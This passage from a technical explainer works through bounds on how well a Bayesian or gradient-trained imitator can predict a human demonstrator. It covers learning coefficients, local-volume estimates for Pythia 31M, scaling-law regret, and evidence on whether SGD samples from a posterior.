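Here λ is the learning coefficient, which is at most W/2, and m is the multiplicity, a whole number. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that in singular models the exponent depends on the shape of the divergence around the settings where it is zero.

A network with one hidden unit shows the difference. Suppose each customer has waited one or two hours, with equal probability, and the network's score is u · tanh(v · wait), where tanh is an S-shaped function with tanh(0) = 0. The weights u and v have uniform priors between −1 and 1. One demonstrator escalates half of all requests however long the customer has waited. Another follows the network with u = v = 0.5, so she escalates 56% of requests after one hour and 59% after two.

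| Radius in nats | Mass near the constant 50% policy | Mass near the policy with u = v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−6) | 1.4% | 0.024% |
| 10^(−8) | 0.18% | 0.00024% |

The second policy fixes both weights, apart from a simultaneous change of sign, so its λ is 1, half the number of weights. The constant policy requires only that u or v be zero and leaves the other weight free, so its λ is 1/2.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives the exact definition of the learning coefficient λ, which uses a change of coordinates. Near any setting with zero divergence, suitable coordinates turn the divergence into a product of powers of the coordinates, times a factor that is never zero. If a coordinate appears to the power k in the divergence and to the power h in the volume element, its ratio is (h + 1)/k, and λ is the smallest such ratio. For the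 constant policy, the divergence near u = v = 0 is proportional to u²v², so k is 2 and h is 0 for both coordinates. Both ratios are 1/2, so λ is 1/2, and since two coordinates share this minimum, m is 2.

By the earlier rule for power-law mass, the regret bound grows as λ ln n. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) notes that using half the parameter count, W/2, in place of λ overstates the penalty by (W/2 − λ) · ln n. If a network with a million weights had a λ of 100,000, the overstatement over a million steps would be about 5.5 million nats. Researchers have to estimate λ for a large transformer, the type of network behind most language models, because they don't know its exact value.

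The formula is less useful over short horizons because it describes the limit of a very small radius. With λ = 100,000 and 50,000 steps, the rule gives a radius of 2 nats per step, which is far too large for the formula to apply. The formula also assumes that some setting reproduces the target exactly, which is unlikely when the target is a human's policy.

### Could these results apply to a human?

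The theorems for smooth targets assume a fixed number of inputs, but a human's inputs are long histories. Even with 100 inputs, the rate was useless unless the score had a simple structure. Human behavior might have such a structure, since a person answering an email may first work out what the sender wants and then decide how to reply. However, nobody has shown that each stage depends on only a few quantities.

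It is also unclear what smoothness means for a history made of words. Adding "not" to an instruction changes very little of the text but can reverse what a person does. A network can represent such a sudden change, but it may need large weights, which have low density under a Gaussian prior and increase the sensitivity.

The weight distributions in the theorems often differ from the ones engineers use to initialize networks. Engineers commonly use a Gaussian whose standard deviation is one over the square root of the layer's width, which keeps the signals from growing as they pass through the network. Kong and Kim's condition excludes this Gaussian, because its density at any fixed nonzero weight falls exponentially as the width increases. In a layer of 10,000 units, the log density is about 5,000 nats lower at a weight of 1 than at zero. A network that matches the demonstrator with many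 small weights would avoid most of this drop, but Kong and Kim's approximation theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.

The theorems also assume independent data, which the neighborhood bound doesn't need. The interval argument works for dependent data too, as long as the approximation and the sensitivity hold on every history.

Transformers are harder to cover. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) includes a concentration theorem, but its prior is over the processes that generate the data, not over the transformer's weights, so it doesn't measure how much mass random transformers place near a given policy. The theorem also assumes independent data. Buzaglo and colleagues remark that their counting argument could extend to attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. The student would need spare attention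 heads and no layer normalization, a rescaling step that most transformers include.

For any architecture with discrete weights, counting still gives a lower bound on the prior mass near the human, if some setting of the weights is close to the human. Suppose each weight has 16 random bits, and some setting of a transformer's billion weights matches a person to within ε nats per action. That setting has prior mass 2^(−16 billion), so the negative log of the total prior mass within ε of the person is at most 1.1 × 10^10 nats. This is thousands of times smaller than the 7 × 10^13 nats implied by Christiano's guess for the exact human policy.

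Averaged over 2.5 billion actions, the bound is still 4.4 nats per action, which is no better than guessing uniformly among 84 options. If ten million weights were enough, the bound would be 0.04 nats per action.

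## What do measurements on trained networks show?

Researchers have estimated the prior mass around trained networks, but not around a human's policy. For the small language model Pythia 31M, the estimated negative log of that mass is about 830 million nats, or 39 bits per parameter, which is probably much too high. Separate evidence from loss curves suggests that a large network, averaged over its training, loses roughly 0.2 nats more per token (a word or part of a word) than a perfect predictor of human text. That figure depends on the perfect predictor's own loss, the entropy of human text, which nobody knows.

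### The volume around a trained network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from a trained network, which they call the anchor. They estimate the probability that randomly drawn parameters land in a region around the anchor where networks behave almost as the anchor does. This probability is the anchor's local volume.

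The definition has two parts. The cost of a parameter setting θ is its average KL divergence from the anchor θ* on inputs x from a dataset:

cost(θ) = E_x[ KL( f(x; θ*) || f(x; θ) ) ].

The neighborhood extends from the anchor in each direction until the cost first reaches a cutoff ε, even if the cost falls again farther out. This makes it the largest star domain around the anchor in which the cost stays below ε. A star domain contains the whole straight line from the anchor to each of its points.

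The anchor's distribution comes first in the divergence, so these networks all belong to the KL neighborhood of a demonstrator who behaves exactly like the anchor. That neighborhood also includes networks that behave similarly but lie elsewhere in parameter space, and the local volume doesn't count them. Networks with the same hidden units in a different order add little mass, but nobody knows how much mass lies in less obviously related regions.

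Scherlis and Belrose measure the region by its probability under the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the network, because its ordinary volume can be infinite. In their dataset of handwritten digits, some pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them can take any value without changing the network's behavior.

### Why random directions give too small a volume

To estimate the volume, Scherlis and Belrose pick a random direction u and search for the distance r(u) at which the cost reaches the cutoff. For a network with W parameters, the ordinary volume is

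volume = V · E[ r(u)^W ],

where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in W dimensions. In two dimensions, this is π times the average squared radius. With a Gaussian prior, an integral of the prior density along each direction replaces r(u)^W.

The estimate is correct on average, but almost every run gives a value far too small. With a million parameters, a radius 1% longer gives a volume e^9,950 times as large. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the directions with the longest radii, which are too rare to find by chance.

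Suppose the neighborhood is an ellipsoid, with a radius of 0.1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean, 1. But a random direction points partly along every axis, so the short axes limit the radius in that direction to about 0.14. With 4,810 parameters, a volume estimate based on that radius is typically too small by a factor of about 10^4,100.

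Large overestimates of the volume are very unlikely. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating it by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. An overestimate by 100 orders of magnitude therefore has probability at most 10^(−100), and it would hardly change a logarithm in the hundreds of millions. In practice, the method gives a lower bound on the volume and so an upper bound on its negative log.

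Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate with preconditioning, which samples the flatter directions more often. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P with determinant 1, measure the radius along v = Pu, and divide the result by |v|^W to correct for the uneven sampling. In the ellipsoid example, the ideal matrix stretches the long axes tenfold and shrinks the short ones tenfold, so every sample gives the exact volume.

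For a real network, the ideal preconditioning matrix is unknown. One substitute comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the cost function curves around the anchor. Another comes from Adam, a common training algorithm that already keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient. Since overestimates are so unlikely, the preconditioner that gives the largest volume estimate is the most accurate.

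### Results for three networks

The smallest network in the experiments has 4,810 parameters and classifies handwritten digits. Preconditioning with the full Hessian gave almost the same volume as no preconditioning. The Hessian's diagonal alone worked much better, as did Adam's squared gradients. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and suggest that the flattest directions at the anchor may not line up with the longest directions of the neighborhood.

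Scherlis and Belrose used an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters to test whether the estimates reflect a real property of networks. They trained one version normally and "poisoned" another by also training it to do badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned version fitted its training data but did worse on new images. It ended with the smaller local volume, as they had predicted for a network that had learned something more complicated. However, its volume was the larger one for much of training and became the smaller one only at around 30,000 steps.

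For Pythia 31M, the divergence was measured on 20 passages totaling 10,926 tokens. A random draw from the initialization distribution has an estimated probability of about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8) of landing within 0.01 nats of the trained model. The volume shrank during training, quickly at first and then more gradually.

### What the Pythia estimate means for the bound

The negative log of this probability is 8.3 × 10^8 nats, or 1.2 billion bits, which is 39 bits for each of about 30.5 million parameters. An ordinary file reproduces the network exactly with only 32 bits per parameter, so the true mass may be much larger than the estimate.

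Some of the 39 bits may be real, though, because a Gaussian prior, unlike a file format, penalizes large weights. If training had made a typical weight five times its initial size, the penalty alone would add about 12 nats, or 17 bits, per parameter.

The small test sample causes an error in the opposite direction. It contains at most 10,926 different tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000. The parameters that represent the other tokens as inputs don't affect the network's predictions on the sample, so the method treats them as free to vary. On a larger sample, the neighborhood would probably be smaller.

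Suppose the demonstrator reads human-written text and chooses each next token exactly as Pythia 31M would. An imitator whose prior is Pythia's initialization distribution then has a regret of at most

8.3 × 10^8 + 0.01n nats

over n tokens. The two terms are equal at about 8 × 10^10 tokens, where the bound is 0.02 nats per token. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), the Pythia models trained for 143,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which is more than three times that horizon.

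Shrinking the radius increases the negative log volume only slightly. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff, the volume fell roughly as ε^(W/2), so a radius ten times smaller adds 1.15 nats per parameter, or 35 million nats, which is 4% of the total. At 8.3 × 10^10 tokens, the best radius is about 0.0002 nats, and using it lowers the bound from 1.7 billion nats to 0.9 billion, or 0.011 nats per token.

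This slope is much steeper than other measurements of neural networks would suggest. Scherlis and Belrose attribute it to their choice of KL divergence or to the Gaussian prior. The sampling method could also produce it. Suppose a network has a million parameters and half of them have no effect on behavior, so the true exponent is 250,000. Almost every random direction still changes some of the parameters that matter, so the radius in that direction shrinks in proportion to √ε. The method raises that radius to the millionth power and gets an exponent of 500,000.

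### The distance to the human authors

The neighborhood surrounds Pythia rather than the people who wrote the text. The writers' divergence from Pythia equals Pythia's loss on their text minus the entropy of that text. Engineers can measure the loss but can only estimate the entropy by extrapolation.

The extrapolations differ by far more than the 0.01-nat radius around Pythia. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits the losses of four language models on the same collection of web text and gets floors between 0.71 and 0.84 bits per character, a range of about 0.4 nats per token. For one of these models, the floor is 0.69 bits per character on Wikipedia and 1.20 on poetry. The true entropy could be lower than any of these floors if human text has patterns that current models miss.

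A bound on the imitator's total loss, rather than its regret, doesn't need the entropy. The proof of the neighborhood bound also shows that

total loss ≤ −ln Prior(networks with loss at most L) + nL,

where L is an average loss per token on human text. Scherlis and Belrose define a local volume based on loss too, but they concentrate on KL neighborhoods, which are more compact and easier to measure.

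A network can be close to Pythia and still have a different loss on human text. Suppose that in some context people use a word 1% of the time, Pythia gives it a probability of one in a million, and a neighboring network gives it one in a trillion. The neighbor's divergence from Pythia is only about 0.00001 nats, because the divergence weights the word by Pythia's probability for it. But the neighbor's expected loss on human text in that context is 0.14 nats higher than Pythia's.

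### Reading regret from a loss curve

Many language models train on each piece of text only once. Engineers record the network's loss on each batch before using that batch to update the parameters. The recorded losses therefore measure how well the network predicts new text, and their sum is the total log loss of a learner that starts untrained.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used this sum to measure how well deep networks compress data, a method called prequential or online coding. The labels of the MNIST handwritten digits took 4,100 bits, about 2% of their uncompressed length. This equals 2,840 nats, or 0.05 nats for each of the 60,000 labels. If every digit is unambiguous, a perfect predictor would have zero loss, so all 2,840 nats are regret.

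Human text is not so predictable. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, split the expected total into two parts:

total loss = Σₜ (entropy of the text at step t) + Σₜ E[ KL(P* || Pₜ) ],

where P* is the true distribution and Pₜ is the network after t updates. The second sum is the regret. On a graph of loss against tokens, it is the area between the loss curve and the entropy.

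This directly measures regret, apart from the unknown entropy, but it is the regret of a network trained by gradient descent. It doesn't measure prior mass. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove a connection between a similar sum and the description length of the trained parameters, but under the distribution of networks that the training algorithm produces as the labels vary, not the distribution that initializes the network. Their theorem also assumes that the final network fits its training labels almost perfectly, and a language model that loses about 2 nats per token is far from doing so. Their experiments covered only image classifiers.

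A related measurement uses the final loss in place of the unknown entropy. Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define epiplexity as the length of the program that gives the shortest total description of a dataset, counting both the program and the data, within a limit on computing time. They estimate it by the area between the loss curve and the network's final loss. The regret is this area plus the number of tokens times the final network's remaining excess loss:

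regret ≈ (area above the final loss) + n · (final loss − entropy).

The estimate of epiplexity is heuristic. It subtracts one upper bound on a description length from another, and the difference is not necessarily an upper bound on anything. The argument behind it also doesn't guarantee a program that runs within the time limit.

### A worked example from a scaling law

A scaling law predicts a language model's loss from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D. A well-known law comes from the 2022 work that produced the Chinchilla model. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the original data and found that the published fit was poor, because the fitting procedure had stopped too early and the published constants were rounded. Their corrected law is

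loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658.

The first term estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term depends on the network's size and doesn't change with more training, so it acts like a fixed divergence per step. The third term shrinks as the network trains on more text.

Adding up the excess over 1.8172 from the first token to the last gives

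total excess ≈ D · 482.01 / N^0.3478 + (2085.43 / 0.6342) · D^0.6342,

where 0.6342 is 1 − 0.3658. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion training tokens.

| Part of the excess | Total, in nats | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | 1.1 × 10^11 | 0.08 |
| Learning from data | 1.7 × 10^11 | 0.12 |
| Both | 2.8 × 10^11 | 0.20 |

By the end of training, the data term has fallen to 0.075 nats per token, but the size term is still 0.081. Another trillion tokens would add at least 81 billion nats of excess loss from the size term alone.

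The law describes the final losses of many separate runs, but the calculation treats it as the loss curve of a single run. Engineers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, which reduces its final loss, so the real area is probably larger.

The total also depends on the fitted constants. With the original constants, it is 4.0 × 10^11 nats, over 40% more than with the corrected ones. If the true entropy is 0.1 nats below the fitted floor, the corrected total rises by half, to 4.2 × 10^11. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits the same kind of law to Wikipedia text using two different sets of training runs. The constant on the size term is 4.26 million in one fit and 239 in the other. A different exponent can offset much of such a gap within the range of the data, but not far outside it. The method of counting parameters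 seems to matter less. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the main Chinchilla results hold under three ways of counting them.

For a network the size of Pythia 31M, the corrected law gives a size term of about 1.2 nats per token, which is about 120 times the radius of 0.01 nats. This estimate is an extrapolation, since the smallest models used to fit the law had 70 million parameters. A smaller neighborhood around Pythia would improve the bound for predicting Pythia, but would barely improve the bound for predicting human authors.

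A larger network would give a tighter bound, even with a large prior term. Suppose the prior term were still 27 nats (39 bits) per parameter for larger networks, and that the neighbors of the best network of each size had a loss at most 0.01 nats per token higher than that network's. Over 1.4 trillion tokens, the bound would then be tightest at about 4 billion parameters. The prior term would be 1.1 × 10^11 nats and the size term 3.1 × 10^11, for a bound of about 0.31 nats per token above the fitted floor. That is only about one and a half times the estimated excess for Chinchilla.

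For a lifetime of 2.5 billion actions, each counted as one token, the same assumptions favor a network of 36 million parameters and give a much weaker bound, about 1.5 nats per action. Nobody has tested either assumption.

### Shorter descriptions of trained networks

The area between Chinchilla's training loss curve and its final loss is about 6 × 10^10 nats, or 1.25 bits per parameter. This is a heuristic estimate, but Qiu and colleagues get a similar figure, about 1 bit per parameter, from an explicit code for language models trained with a near-optimal balance of size and data.

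Their method, requential coding, trains a student network on text it generates itself. At each step, the student proposes many batches of text, and a teacher network selects one so that the selected batch follows the teacher's distribution. The code records only the index of the selected batch, which takes about KL(teacher || student) bits. Anyone with the code, the student's initial parameters, the training procedure and the random seed can regenerate the batches and repeat the training without the teacher. Producing the code can be extremely slow, so Qiu and colleagues usually calculate its length instead.

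Such a code also defines a prior. Feeding random bits into the decoder produces a student that has an ℓ-bit code with probability at least 2^(−ℓ). A Bayesian mixture over everything the decoder can produce therefore has a total loss at most ℓ ln 2 nats higher than the student's. For a network with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, a code of 1 bit per parameter makes this gap at most about 7 × 10^8 nats, or 0.035 nats per token over a horizon of 20 billion tokens. The student's own excess loss is added to this.

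This prior favors networks that training can reach from one particular starting point, so it is weak evidence about the mass under the initialization distribution. But it shows that a designer could in principle choose a prior under which a good language model takes about 1 bit per parameter to encode instead of 39, although running the full mixture would still be impossible.

### Learning coefficients of language models

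Volume falls as ε^λ as the radius ε shrinks, where λ is the learning coefficient, so a radius ten times smaller adds 2.3λ nats to the negative log prior mass. For Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Urdshals and colleagues estimate coefficients in the hundreds. With a coefficient of 500, a tenfold smaller radius would add about 1,150 nats, compared with the 35 million nats implied by the local volume of Pythia 31M.

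The two figures describe very different distances from the trained network. Urdshals and colleagues use a noisy form of gradient descent to draw parameter settings around the trained ones, with a preference for low loss. Their estimate is

λ ≈ τ · (average loss of the sampled networks − loss of the trained network),

where a larger τ means a stronger preference for low loss. They set τ to 30, and the loss is an average per token. A coefficient of 300 therefore means that the sampled networks lose 10 nats more per token than the trained one. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens loses just 10.8 nats. If λ were 15 million, half of Pythia 31M's parameter count, sampling at an average excess of 0.01 nats would require a τ of about 1.5 billion.

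Urdshals and colleagues list the "unrealistic values" for large networks among the problems with current practice. They also note that the estimates depend on τ, and that the theory behind the sampling method requires assumptions that may not hold for neural networks.

Relative changes in the estimates seem more trustworthy than their absolute values. The researchers rounded each model's parameters to fewer and fewer possible values until its loss rose by 0.5 nats. Over a wide range of training checkpoints, the number of possible values at that point increased almost linearly with the estimated coefficient. However, their approximate formula for the number of bits needed per parameter is (λ/W) · log₂(1/ε), which gives only 0.00000007 bits for a coefficient λ of 500, a model with W = 6.9 billion parameters and a tolerance ε of 0.5 nats.

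Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, confirm that the usual sampling settings move weights by several times their own size and change the model's predictions. Keeping the samples close enough to preserve the predictions creates a different problem, because the restriction itself then determines the result. They instead vary one component of Pythia-1B at a time and work out how sharply the divergence rises in each direction. If the divergence is quadratic, the estimated coefficient is

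½ Σᵢ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the curvature in direction i and r is the allowed scale of movement. With τr² = 100, a direction with a curvature of 1 adds 0.495, while one with a curvature of 0.0001 adds only 0.005. The estimate therefore counts the directions that matter at a chosen resolution, and a different resolution gives a different count. Ji and colleagues measured behavior only on a bracket-matching task, so their results don't give a coefficient for the whole model on ordinary text.

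| Method | What it measures | Result for language models | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local volume | Prior mass of one region around a trained network | About 39 bits per parameter for Pythia 31M | The network's distance from human authors |
| Loss curve | Regret of a network during training | About 0.2 nats per token for Chinchilla, from a scaling law | The entropy of human text |
| Learning coefficient | How fast the volume shrinks with the radius | Hundreds for Pythia models | The volume itself, and the rate at small radii |

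Scherlis and Belrose suggest combining sampling with volume estimation through thermodynamic integration, which adds up the results of sampling at many values of τ. If K(θ) is the divergence per step of network θ from the demonstrator and w is the prior, then

−ln ∫ exp(−n·K(θ)) w(dθ) = ∫₀ⁿ (average of K at strength τ) dτ.

The left side is the sharper form of the neighborhood bound over n steps. At τ = 0, the samples come from the prior, and as τ increases they move toward the demonstrator. The method would be much slower than measuring radii, and it would work only if the sampler found all the important regions at every τ. Replacing K with the loss on human text would give a bound on the imitator's total loss without needing an anchor or the entropy.

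## Does the bound hold for a network trained by gradient descent?

The neighborhood bound applies to a weighted average over every candidate policy. Nobody can compute that average for a large network, so engineers train one network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the training data. The bound applies to the trained network only if it predicts the demonstrator about as well as the average would.

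### Splitting a learner's loss

Let g(a | hₜ) be the probability that some learner gives to action a at step t, and let m be the Bayesian mixture as before. Then

total loss of g = total loss of m + Σₜ ln( m(aₜ | hₜ) / g(aₜ | hₜ) ).

The equation holds for any learner, since the mixture's probabilities cancel. The last sum is the approximation gap. Subtracting the demonstrator's loss and averaging over her interactions gives

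regret of g ≤ −ln Prior(B) + nε + expected approximation gap.

Prior mass near the demonstrator limits only the mixture's part of this total. A gap of 0.01 nats per token would add 14 billion nats over the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla.

The gap can also be negative. On the second help-desk request, the mixture gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.757. A learner that followed only the selective policy would have given it 0.9, and its loss would have been 0.17 nats lower. The gap can't be negative when averaged over demonstrators drawn from the prior, because no predictor has a lower average loss than the mixture. But the trained network may predict a particular human better than the mixture does.

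### Variational posteriors

Variational methods replace the posterior with the closest distribution in a simpler family, often one in which each weight of the network is an independent Gaussian. For any distribution q over policies,

average loss under q + KL(q || prior) = mixture's loss + KL(q || posterior).

Engineers choose q to minimize the left side, which is also the length of a code for the whole record. This code is longer than the mixture's total loss by exactly KL(q || posterior).

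The earlier lower bound on a network's prior mass used a separate small interval for each weight. If the family includes uniform distributions over such intervals, the best q's expected code length satisfies the same bound as the mixture's loss.

This is the number of nats needed to describe a record after seeing all of it. An imitator that refits q after each action and predicts with the new q has no such guarantee. Suppose the posterior has 99% of its weight on a policy that never escalates password requests and 1% on a policy that sometimes does. A variational posterior that keeps only the first policy is 0.01 nats from the exact posterior, but its loss is infinite the first time the demonstrator escalates a request.

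Most of the theory is instead about whether variational posteriors concentrate near the truth. Ohn and Lin credit Zhang and Gao (2020) with general conditions for this. Ohn and Lin's own method fits a variational posterior to each of several network sizes and combines the results. They prove that the combination concentrates at the best possible rate in several deep-learning problems.

The data processing inequality limits the effect of the extra divergence. If the exact posterior gives weight s to policies far from the demonstrator's, a variational posterior at divergence K from the exact one gives them at most (K + ln 2) / ln(1/s). With s = e^(−1000), this limit is 0.17% for K = 1 nat and 10% for K = 100 nats.

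### The single most probable policy

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, study an imitator that predicts with whichever candidate currently has the most posterior weight. They point out that training a neural network with a suitable penalty on complexity is roughly a search for this candidate. If the demonstrator's policy has prior weight w, the imitator's expected total squared error in the action probabilities over all steps is at most 21/w. The limit for the mixture is ln(1/w). With w = 1/1000, the limit is 21,000 for this imitator and 6.9 for the mixture.

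A help-desk version of one of their examples shows why the limit for an imitator that follows only the most probable candidate can't be logarithmic. The demonstrator escalates every request. One of 1,000 candidates also always escalates. The other 999 switch from escalating to answering everything, one at request 1, another at request 2, and so on up to request 999. The prior weights are almost equal, but candidates that switch earlier have slightly more. The most probable surviving candidate is therefore always the one about to switch, so the imitator is wrong 999 times in a row. Each mistake eliminates only about a thousandth of the prior weight. The mixture, which averages the predictions of all the survivors, has a total loss of about 6.9 nats.

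Poland and Hutter also study an imitator that picks the best candidate separately for each possible next action. The scores usually add up to too much, because different actions favor different candidates, and rescaling them adds loss. In their proof, the rescaling accounts for the whole 1/w term, and everything else adds at most ln(1/w). In the help-desk example, this imitator gives each action a probability of about one half on each of 999 requests, and its total loss is about 692 nats.

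*Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* confirms that the exponential gap is "no proof artifact". The imitator's log loss can be even worse than its squared error. If the only candidates are a policy that escalates on a fair coin flip and one that never escalates, with equal prior weights, then the policy that never escalates becomes more probable after one answered request. If the demonstrator is flipping a coin, an imitator that follows the more probable policy has infinite expected log loss on the next request.

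Poland and Hutter give another example in which they consider the worst case tolerable. The candidates are coins with different biases, and the total error again grows in proportion to 1/w, but the error at each step shrinks like 1/n for a very long time.

A stronger penalty restores a logarithmic bound. Suppose the imitator chooses the candidate π with the lowest value of

log loss on the data + 2 ln(1/w(π)).

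Ordinary Bayes would count the prior term once. Counting it twice selects the most probable candidate under the fractional posterior with η = 1/2. For N independent episodes, the inequality that Brinda and Klusowski state gives

expected divergence per episode ≤ min over π of { KL(demonstrator || π) + 2 ln(1/w(π)) / N }.

The left side of the bound uses the Bhattacharyya divergence, which lies between squared Hellinger distance and KL divergence. With w = 1/1000 on the exact policy, about 1,400 episodes bring the bound down to 0.01. The demonstrator doesn't have to be a candidate. If all candidates have equal weight, the penalty doesn't affect which one is chosen, so minimizing log loss is enough.

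The bound applies to a new episode drawn from the same distribution as the training episodes. It doesn't rule out the 999 mistakes above, which occur within a single history. It also doesn't limit log loss, because the chosen policy may give probability zero to something the demonstrator occasionally does. Brinda and Klusowski warn that when every candidate is wrong, the method may never settle on the best one.

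### One draw from the posterior

*Consistency Theorems for Discrete Bayesian Learning* (Poland, 2006) adds a predictor that draws one candidate at random from the posterior before each prediction. The table compares the three methods on the example with 1,000 candidates, assuming each imitator draws its action from its own prediction.

| Method | Expected wrong actions | General limit on total squared Hellinger distance |
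|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 6.5 | ln(1/w), or 6.9 |
| Most probable candidate | 999 | 21/w, or 21,000 |
| One random draw per request | 6.5 | A constant times Π · ln(1/w), where Π · ln(1/w) is 48 |

Here Π is the entropy potential, which is the highest entropy the candidates' weights could reach if evidence lowered any of them except the demonstrator's, by any amounts, and the weights were then rescaled to sum to 1. It is of order ln(1/w) if the prior puts little weight on its long tail of candidates, but otherwise it can be as large as order 1/w. Poland's theorem also requires the demonstrator's exact policy to have positive weight.

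On average, this imitator acts exactly as the mixture does, but by Jensen's inequality its log loss is higher. In the example, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of never drawing a candidate that is about to switch, so its log loss is almost certainly infinite.

A trained network resembles a single policy drawn from the posterior, which the engineer uses in every episode. Suppose 1% of the posterior weight is on a policy that deletes customer records in every episode. If the engineer draws a new policy for each of a million episodes, records are deleted in about 10,000 of them. If the engineer draws one policy for all million, there is a 99% chance that no episode has deletions and a 1% chance that every episode does.

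Prior mass near the truth can't alone guarantee a good single draw, because the draw also depends on where the posterior weight is. *Privacy for Free* (2015) shows that one posterior sample converges to the truth if and only if the posterior does. In Barron's counterexample, the mixture predicts well, but a single draw would at times almost certainly be one of the rough densities, which are far from the truth.

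### The case for gradient descent as a posterior sampler

Gradient descent might produce something like a posterior draw because it starts from random weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) also adds noise by estimating each update from a small random batch of data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that with a constant step size, SGD moves toward an optimum and then bounces around it. An engineer can tune the settings so that the bouncing approximates a posterior.

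According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample the true posterior if its noise had the right strength, equal in every direction and constant throughout training. It would then reach each minimum with a probability proportional to the evidence for it, which combines the prior mass around the minimum with how well the networks there fit the data.

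According to a related idea, the volume hypothesis, trained networks generalize, or do well on new data, because the weight settings that generalize well fill far more of the space of settings that fit the training data than those that don't. Chiang and colleagues named the hypothesis in 2022 and tested it by drawing random weights until a network fit the training data, a procedure they called Guess and Check. This amounts to drawing from the posterior for a learner that rejects any candidate with a training error.

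The most detailed evidence that SGD resembles Bayesian sampling comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. They did this a million times from different random initial weights, stopping each run once the network made no training errors, and recorded how each trained network labeled the same 100 test images.

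A few dozen of the about 10^30 possible ways to label 100 images accounted for 90% of the trained networks. Mingard and colleagues estimated the Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian process, which describes random networks in the limit of infinite width. The same labelings dominated a million samples from the Gaussian process, usually with probabilities within a factor of ten of SGD's. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Results were broadly similar with other optimizers, other architectures and a set of movie reviews.

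The labelings that appeared in both samples covered 99.96% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 97.7% of SGD's. About 2.3% of the trained networks therefore produced labelings that never appeared in a million Bayesian samples. For an imitator that must avoid rare disasters, that 2.3% could matter more than the agreement on the rest. A comparison on 100 images also can't detect differences on unusual inputs, and it doesn't test the probabilities that an imitator needs to get right.

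### Tests since 2024

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the infinite-width approximation doesn't apply to practical networks. They sampled finite networks directly, which limited them to very small training sets. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, random networks that fit the data had an average test accuracy of 82.8%. SGD reached 83.6% from the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues used, but 96.3% from standard ones. Chiang and colleagues' starting weights were so large that the loss almost vanished as soon as the network fit the data, which effectively stopped training. Widening the networks improved the accuracy of SGD but not of random sampling.

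*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that Guess and Check and gradient descent can generalize very differently. The task is to reconstruct a matrix from too few measurements, using a product of weight matrices as the model. As the model gets wider, Guess and Check becomes no better than a random network that ignores the data, while earlier theorems show that gradient descent does well. But as layers are added, Guess and Check approaches perfect generalization if the units are linear and the Gaussian weights are suitably normalized.

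Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of data explains some of the disagreement. They note that another 2026 study, with much more data, found that typical low-loss networks often generalized at least as well as trained ones. To study amounts of data in between, they used a random walk, with some runs taking almost four weeks. The walk avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. They worked out how many networks have each combination from how strongly the walk had to avoid it to visit all combinations equally.

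The networks had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1. The table gives test accuracies for the smallest network. The random-sampling figure is the most common accuracy among networks with no training errors.

| Training images | Digits, random sampling | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random sampling | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
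| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

In all twelve combinations of three architectures, two datasets and two versions of gradient descent, the advantage of training shrank as the number of images rose from 30 to 300. Between 300 and 600 images, it grew in four of the twelve, and at 600 it was still 5 to 14 percentage points. It is unclear whether more data would eliminate it. Pakman and colleagues also caution that their networks differ from ordinary ones, which have continuous weights.

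These experiments are evidence against treating gradient descent as a posterior sampler, but they don't show that a trained network violates the neighborhood bound. Where the methods differed, gradient descent was usually more accurate. The experiments also compare gradient descent with single random networks, but the bound applies to the average of those networks, which can be much more accurate than any one of them. And the experiments measure accuracy, whereas the approximation gap depends on log loss.

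### Inside a basin and between basins

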